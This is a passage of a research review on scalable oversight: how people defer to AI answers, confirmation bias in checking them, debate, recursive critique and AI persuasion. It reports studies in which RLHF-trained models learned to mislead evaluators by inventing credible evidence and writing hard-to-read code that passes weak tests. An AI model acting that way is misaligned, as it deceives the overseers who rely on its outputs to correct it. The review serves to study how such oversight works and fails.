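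The model also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, so people went from slightly underestimating their accuracy to overestimating it by about 5 points.

Participants said they cross-examined the model. Some asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation each time to see whether its answers conflicted. If cross-examination produced the gain, people can find errors in answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, which scalable oversight requires.

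### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggested a less encouraging explanation in *Confirmation bias*: participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole gain on MMLU. Let k be the share of questions that people know, and suppose they guess the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right. Then

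k + (1 − k) × 0.25 = 0.572, which gives k ≈ 0.43.

If they accept the model's answer instead of guessing, their accuracy is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76,

almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, about 5 points less than participants achieved, so they probably did something more there, such as checking the quotations that the model found. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model is equally accurate on those questions and the others.

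Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in the original conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering wrongly, and they did best when they sent none. The gap was larger in a replication with a stronger model (3.6 and 5.8). On QuALITY, the number of messages made no significant difference.

These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong even if every message helped.

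Other experiments suggest that people behave in roughly this way. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the participants who were least confident in their first answer adopted the AI's in 81.8% of cases, and the most confident did so in 35.9%. Jones and colleagues found that only people who had been very confident in their first answer were easier for an AI to persuade of the truth than of a falsehood. People without a firm view were about equally easy to persuade of either.

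The strategy is sensible for someone who just wants good answers, but it becomes less useful as a check on AI as models improve. Under the same assumptions, a person adds k × (1 − m) to the accuracy of a model that is right with probability m. With k at 43%, that is 18 percentage points for a model that is 57% accurate but only 2 for one that is 95% accurate. The real gain would probably be smaller still, because a model that knows more will tend to make its remaining mistakes on questions that people can't answer either.

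### Reading the case for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that most people would know little about. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. Participants could chat with GPT-3.5 but use no other source. The researchers had asked the model the questions directly beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

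A random half of the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. One argument always opposed the answer the AI preferred, so it served as a critique of that answer even when the answer was correct.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% afterwards. But they would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's answer every time, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007).

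When an AI is usually right, it is hard to do better than accepting all its answers. Checking them raises accuracy only if people reject more wrong answers than right ones. With 25% of the answers wrong, they must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. The participants rejected 72 of 192 wrong answers (37.5%). Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of the right ones, so they would have needed to reject more than 54% of the wrong ones for checking to help. If the AI were right 95% of the time, even someone who rejected only 5% of its right answers would have to reject over 95% of its wrong ones.

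The figure of 72 also overstates how well people detected errors. In 20 of these cases, the AI had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, participants had found no useful information, already knew the answer, broke the rules or apparently chose the right answer by mistake. In the remaining 40, they had got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would not expose the errors of a model that was wrong but consistent.

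### Better at catching errors, but worse Brier scores

Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. How much the two groups improved did not differ significantly in the planned test. But the arguments reduced the influence of the AI's answer. On average, the odds people gave the AI's answer rose by a factor of about 2.9 if they had read both arguments and 5.0 if they hadn't. Someone who started at 50% would end at 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

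People who read both arguments were also more accurate on questions the AI got wrong (p < 0.001), although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. If those questions account for the whole 4-point difference between the groups, accuracy on them was about 16 points higher.

Even so, these readers had worse Brier scores. The Brier score measures the quality of stated probabilities as the average of

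(1 − probability given to the correct answer)²,

so lower is better. Readers of both arguments scored 0.376 and the others 0.329. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the score but doesn't change which group did better.)

An invented example shows how this can happen. One person gives the AI's answer a probability of 75% on all four questions, and another gives it 60%. Both favour the AI's answer every time, so both are right on three of the four. Their Brier scores are

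(3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) / 4 = 0.19 and (3 × 0.40² + 0.60²) / 4 = 0.21.

The more doubtful person loses a little on each of the three questions where the AI is right, and gains only on the one where it is wrong. If the AI were right on half the questions, the scores would be 0.31 and 0.26, and the doubtful person would do better. Recchia and colleagues explain their result in the same way. The group that had not read the arguments trusted the AI more, and the AI was usually right. The researchers warn that the difference may not recur under other conditions.

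### Twenty minutes of research per question

The participants in this experiment spent a median of seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers who had completed a short trial version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, split evenly among contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban.

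Participants first gave a probability for each of the two possible answers. They then read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, knowing that such answers were right most of the time, and gave new probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide them in checking its answer. Unlike a critique, this guidance suggests where to look for a flaw without claiming that there is one.

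| Participants | Right with guidance | Right without guidance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |
| Both waves | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |

The guidance did not help. Judging by how widely scores varied between participants, its true effect was probably between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 1. Participants spent roughly 1,700 hours in total on their research and were slightly less accurate than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

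In the first wave, people with guidance did significantly worse. Before the second wave, the researchers clarified the instructions, allowed people to stop once they felt sure, and offered $15 for each correct answer. Any of these changes might have removed the harm. But the second wave was small, and the two waves' results differ by less than two standard errors, so the difference could be due to chance.

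Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers or guidance. They were also right 73% of the time, but their individual scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have helped weaker participants and held back stronger ones, but this is only a possibility, because the group was small and the experimenters did not assign people to it at random.

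### More confident in wrong answers

Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even on the questions it had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even if the claim did not settle the question.

The AAAI conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasons that some participants gave. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

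That reasoning is not always bad. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up contrary evidence for 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones (invented numbers). Someone who finds no such evidence should become more confident, because the probability that the AI is right is now

(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 82%.

When the search does turn up contrary evidence, the probability falls to 43%. Across the AI's wrong answers, a careful researcher's confidence should average 0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 43%, or 66%. That is down from 75%, even though confidence should rise on most of the individual questions. The participants' average confidence in the wrong answers rose, so something misled them.

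The result may have causes other than confirmation bias. There were only twelve wrong answers, all on points that had misled GPT-4, and the web pages people found may have been misleading on the same points. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, reported that people who searched online to check false news could come to believe it more. Some participants may also have trusted GPT-4 too little at first, then adjusted their trust toward its real accuracy, which would raise their confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

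To separate these explanations, researchers could have three groups research the same question online after seeing the right answer, the wrong answer or no answer, with both answers presented as the AI's. If the group shown the wrong answer ended up more confident in it than the group shown no answer, the web pages alone could not explain the difference.

Replacing people with AI evaluators would not necessarily remove the bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that could use tools to check another AI agent's work. Every judge reversed some correct verdicts when given a false note about the verdict of an earlier check. Notes that the agent had failed had more effect than notes that it had succeeded. The judges often collected the right evidence but shaped their investigation to reach the suggested verdict.

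### What the guidance looked like

One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in one word, which was *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other. GPT-4 wrote that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream", and chose the option with *klaku*. The table paraphrases GPT-4's six questions for checking this answer. The last column gives an assessment of whether a reply to each question could help someone choose between the options.

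| Question in the guidance | GPT-4's priority | Useful for choosing? |
|---|---|---|
| What does *klaku* mean? | High | Yes |
| What does *krixa* mean? | High | Yes |
| Does the opening mean "At the funeral, I"? | Medium | No, both options contain it |
| Do the words around *klaku* mean "can only"? | Medium | No, both options contain them |
| Is there a better translation than these two? | Low | No, participants had to pick one of the two |
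| Do any idioms or nuances of Lojban matter here? | Low | Perhaps |

The two useful questions are the ones a reader would think of without help. In a screen recording that Recchia and colleagues describe, a participant searched for both words and found a dictionary that defined *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling. The other questions could easily increase confidence in the AI's answer without giving any reason to prefer it. For example, someone who confirms that the opening phrase is correct has verified part of the AI's explanation, but that part is equally true of the rejected option.

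### Why sensible guidance may not have helped

Recchia and colleagues offer several explanations, but the experiment did not test them separately, so they remain hypotheses.

The guidance may have kept people's attention on the AI's view of the problem. GPT-4 wrote the questions after reading its own answer, so if the answer missed the decisive point, the questions could easily miss it too. One participant described researching each question to see whether the results agreed with the AI. This might explain why people with guidance moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as the others did, but moved less towards its right ones. The guidance seems to have made them more doubtful in general but no better at recognising errors. Guidance from a different model, or from one that had not seen the answer, might work better.

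Many of the questions were also of little value. For the twelve problems that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 28 of the 72 questions (39%) likely to lead a layperson to the right answer. The share was lowest for Lojban (4 of 18) and highest for surgery (10 of 18). GPT-4's priority labels were of some use: the experts judged 22 of the 43 questions it marked high priority likely to help, but only 6 of the other 29. Someone who divided 20 minutes equally among all six questions would have had just over three minutes for each, and would have spent most of the time on questions that were unlikely to help.

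Even a good question may not help someone who can't interpret what they find. A layperson can look up an exception to a rule of evidence and still not know whether it applies to the case. However, the two best unaided researchers answered most of the questions with a search engine. Recchia and colleagues trained a newer model on recordings of how the top performers worked, but it did no better than when they just asked it for the answer, so it is unclear why those people succeeded.

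Lack of motivation is another possible reason. The change in pay between the waves fits this idea, but people in the second wave became more confident in wrong answers despite the bonus. In the first experiment, telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference.

A larger study found that financial incentives help only partly. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and let some of them consult an AI that was almost always wrong. In one experiment, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and more than doubled average confidence. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they consulted the AI a little less often, but access to it still lowered the share from 33%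 to 17%. Access also nearly eliminated the answer "I don't know", which participants could always give without penalty. An evaluator who must choose between two verdicts can't give that answer, so nobody can tell from the verdict alone whether it is a guess.

In Google DeepMind's experiments, showing people quotations without a verdict did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, everyone in the main groups read the AI's answer and reasoning before starting their research. Guidance might work better if people used it before reading the AI's reasoning, but no group in the experiment did so.

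### How far the results reach

Recchia and colleagues draw narrow conclusions. They tested two simple methods on questions with two possible answers, using mostly non-expert participants. They write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly" and that the bias may be weaker when answers are easier to evaluate. The models are also old (the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023). A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on these questions and write better guidance, but its remaining mistakes might be harder for people to find.

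They recommend that tests of stronger methods include a group of people who see the AI's preferred answer and its reasons. They knew of no published test in which another method helped people judge a frontier model better than this baseline did. Many studies make the baseline easier to beat by having an AI adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so that deferring to it scores only 50%. For example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that a debate between two AIs raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser brought no improvement. However, they had assigned that adviser the right and wrong answers equally often.

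## Opposing critiques and answers trained to convince

Ordinary training may teach a model to defend wrong answers even when no one assigns it to, because in RLHF, a wrong answer that convinces people earns as much reward as a right one.

### Answers trained for human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how such training affects evaluators. They trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argue for its choice, and another to write programs for algorithm problems. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

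People then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes to check an answer against the story, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own test inputs. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Accepted before training | Accepted after training | Change |
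|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The paper's abstract reports increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in both cases. Wen and colleagues call these errors false positives, but they are misses in the sense used for critiques, because the evaluator overlooked a flaw. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy.

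After training, the reading model invented more credible evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators found this code hard to follow, so they relied on tests, but wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. They were not careless, since they spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training (558 seconds compared with 540).

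The experiment shows that people need help, but it didn't test whether critiques would provide it, because no evaluator had a critic. The closest evidence is from OpenAI's summary experiment, where critiques helped evaluators find flaws that contractors had deliberately hidden. A critic may have more trouble with flaws that remain after training against human judgement.

### A dispute over the training

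In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model had received only the beginning of each story, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models had received none of the story. The reading model therefore could seldom learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not determine whether its answers were correct.

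Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave the full story to both that model and the general reward model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Part of the original result may therefore have depended on the older model or its instructions.

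They did not repeat the human evaluation, the experiment with the other reward model or the programming experiment. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. However, in another version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

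The original team replies in the same post that popular training software often truncates texts. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check long documents either.

Nobody has challenged the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but there is a dispute over whether normal training produces such models. The new results suggest that whether it does depends on what the judge can check. A reward model needed access to the story to reward correct answers and not just convincing arguments.

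### Debate as a pair of opposed critiques

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to help a judge who can't check an answer alone. Two AI models defend different answers to the same question, and each points out flaws in the other's case. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, then picks a winner. A debate is therefore a pair of opposed critiques, except that each critic has to expect a reply.

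If developers reward the winner, a model should avoid false claims that its opponent can expose. This works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) puts it. The condition seems plausible for a false claim that a program always works, since one failing input refutes it. It is less plausible for a false claim that a long program has some obscure flaw, because the honest side may need to explain most of the program to answer a one-sentence accusation.

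### When judges could read the text

The first human experiments found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for the right or wrong answer to questions about QuALITY stories. Each argument came with one to three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and five times as much if that answer was wrong.

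The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could look through the story. Depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option, judges' accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% when they also saw the quotations, and 68% to 72% when they saw both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments didn't improve accuracy further. This resembles Google DeepMind's later result, in which fact-checkers did best with evidence and no verdict.

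The arguments in this experiment did not respond to each other. So in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counterarguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes with the story. Judges who saw only quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the first turn and 72.2% after the counterarguments. None of the differences was significant.

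Judges could also decline to answer. When they did answer, they were right about 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. When the researchers changed the rewards so that judges should answer only if they were at least 75% sure, accuracy was about 82% to 83% both with and without arguments. The arguments may have led judges to answer when they should have abstained, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

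### When judges could not read the text

Michael and colleagues used the same kind of stories but did not let the judges read them. The judges saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software confirmed were genuine. The debaters were also people, including 12 members of a university debate team. Debaters could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so each round revealed no more than about 1.8% of an average story.

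For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, called a consultant, whom the researchers had assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. A judge's score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds.

A judge who gave the right answer a probability of 90% lost 0.15 points, while one who gave it 10% lost 3.3, before a small penalty for extra rounds. The scoring discouraged overconfidence, and the penalty encouraged judges to stop once they expected to learn little more.

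In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI. They generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. The table compares the accuracy of human judges in the two studies.

| Who argued | Two debaters | One adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | not tested |
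| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo, persuasive versions (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |

Human debates were also shorter, using 68% as many words as sessions with a human adviser. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Michael and colleagues introduced the adviser condition several months after the debates began, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 argued. The researchers suggest that the model was not yet skilled enough to deceive judges or to debate well.

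An analysis of the judges' mistakes supports this view. In 46% of their errors in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a better debater might have found. In 52% of their errors with a human adviser, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser might do even better.

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasiveness more directly, but with AI judges. As debaters became more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, whereas more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. The reason seems to be that skill helped the honest debater more. They expressed this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which

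probability that the honest side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the honest side's advantage in rating points. When two copies of one model debate, this probability is also the judge's accuracy. An advantage of 100 points gives 64%, and one of 200 points gives 76%, the accuracy that the best AI judges reached. Nobody has shown that human judges benefit from more persuasive debaters in the same way, and choosing the best of 16 arguments puts much less pressure on a model than training it to win.

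### Why access to the text matters

Judges who can't read a story start with almost no information, so nearly any genuine quotation helps them. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' sessions, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges could search the story themselves and already had the best quotations from both sides, so the arguments could add much less. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers, who could search the web, also gained nothing from reading two opposing arguments.

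The gain from 60% to 88% in Khan and colleagues' study therefore comes from both learning what the story says and hearing false claims refuted. The comparison with a single adviser better isolates the effect of refutation, because the adviser could also quote the story. It suggests that opposition added about 10 points.

But that adviser was wrong half the time. If an adviser is right with probability a, and the judge is right with probability r when the adviser is right and w when it is wrong, then

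accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w.

Suppose the judge is correct 95% of the time when the adviser is right (r) and 61% of the time when the adviser is wrong (w). These two figures are invented, but they average to the observed 78% when the adviser is right half the time (a = 0.5). If the adviser were right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy would be almost 92%, higher than the 88% with debate. Debate would still be better at exposing the remaining errors, which may matter more than average accuracy.

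Some real evaluators are in the position of these judges, for example when an AI summarises more documents than anyone has time to read. The results apply less well to questions that a quotation can't settle. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that, without hidden information, AI judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

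### Newer debates without a hidden text

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people often hold strong opinions. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% with debate.

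Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it began below the 50% expected from guessing. If reading the debate had only made them abandon their earlier views and guess, their accuracy would have risen by 8.7 points, more than half of the observed 16.3.

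The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate, so the final 57.6% has a standard error of about 5 points and is not clearly above chance. People who questioned a single adviser ended at 48.8%, about 9 points lower, but that difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. The experiment is fairly good evidence that debate weakened mistaken beliefs, but weak evidence that it led people to the truth.

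Combining judgements helped more. When small groups voted, with each vote weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. A company could also keep only the most confident judgements. Those made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the total.

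Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Human judges had more room to improve because they knew less at the start.

### Critiques of critiques

A judge in a debate must still decide which critique to believe. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) proposed that people could instead judge a critique of a critique, on the theory that each further level is easier to judge. (This is a different Wen from the lead researcher on misleading answers.) The team tested the idea with 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data.

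At the first level, people answered multiple-choice questions. At the second, someone read two of these answers, compared them and gave their own answer. At the third, someone read the two answers and two such comparisons, and so on. Each task had 64 questions, and participants had up to 20 minutes for each. The table shows the two tasks that went to the fourth level, an English exam for Chinese students and school mathematics.

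| Level | English: accuracy | Minutes | Confidence (1–5) | Mathematics: accuracy | Minutes | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 49.1% | 18.4 | 3.1 | 66.3% | 14.6 | 3.2 |
| Critique | 58.1% | 17.0 | 3.3 | 82.5% | 14.6 | 3.9 |
| Critique of critiques | 60.9% | 15.8 | 3.5 | 90.6% | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| One level higher | 67.2% | 14.2 | 3.8 | 93.8% | 14.1 | 4.0 |

Accuracy and confidence rose at every level, and people usually took no longer. On three other tasks, accuracy also rose from answers to critiques and from critiques to critiques of critiques. But later participants could draw on more people's work, and much of the improvement could have come from that. When Wen, Lou and colleagues compared a critique of critiques with a majority vote among critiques that took about the same total effort, the critique of critiques had an advantage of zero to 4 points across the five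 tasks. One question is worth 1.6 points, so the largest advantage was under three questions.

The second experiment is more relevant to evaluators of AI because this time AI models wrote the answers and critiques that people read. The same people took part, but they worked on harder questions. The table gives their accuracy for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5, with time in minutes and confidence in brackets.

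| What people read | Mathematics, small model | Mathematics, large model | English, small model | English, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 43.8% (23.2; 2.2) | 43.8% (23.2; 2.2) | 34.4% (22.4; 3.2) | 34.4% (22.4; 3.2) |
| Two AI answers | 53.1% (22.9; 2.6) | 68.8% (25.4; 3.4) | 59.4% (17.6; 3.8) | 67.2% (16.6; 3.9) |
| Also two AI critiques | 56.3% (23.9; 3.2) | 70.3% (21.3; 3.6) | 67.2% (18.1; 3.8) | 64.1% (15.5; 3.9) |
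| Also two critiques of the critiques | 54.7% (16.6; 3.1) | 65.6% (22.9; 3.5) | 64.1% (16.5; 3.8) | 71.9% (16.9; 3.8) |

Wen, Lou and colleagues emphasise that people usually did better than the AI had done at the level they were judging, in ten of twelve comparisons. However, most of the gain came from reading the AI's answers. Adding critiques changed the number of correct verdicts by +2, +1, +5 and −2 out of 64. Adding critiques of those critiques changed it by −1, −3, −2 and +5. These results give no reason to think that another level of AI criticism generally helps people. The researchers removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, which favours a method that compares two answers.

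The method worked less well when AI models replaced the people. Across all questions, critiques mostly did not improve on the models' first answers. On mathematics questions that Qwen2.5-14B found hard, accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 34.6% with critiques and to 35.9% two levels later. When the model read one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right one 55.5% of the time. When both were wrong, it found the right answer only 1.1% of the time. Newer models may well do better, since the ones tested were fairly small and dated from 2024.

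### Changing opinions and misleading evaluators

AI models are now very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after chatting with a persuader for about 14 minutes. On a 100-point scale, elite competitive debaters raised agreement 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

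The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per message, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the persuader had made things up.

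These results do not show that AI can mislead evaluators equally well. There is no answer key for how far someone should agree with a policy, so moving towards the AI's position is not in itself a mistake. The participants also were not paid for accuracy, and nobody argued the other side. Evaluators can also test some claims themselves. If a critic claims that a program crashes on an empty list, an evaluator can run it on one, and the result will not depend on how persuasive the critic is.

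The number of claims could still be a problem, because an evaluator who has time to check only five claims in a 37-claim critique must take the other 32 on trust. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same word limit, and a similar limit on critiques might help. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading would not help evaluators much, because a company may use a mistaken verdict for training long before then.

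Evaluators can also miss flaws when they are able to check an answer. The evaluators who judged programs written by a model trained for approval could run them on any input, but still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.
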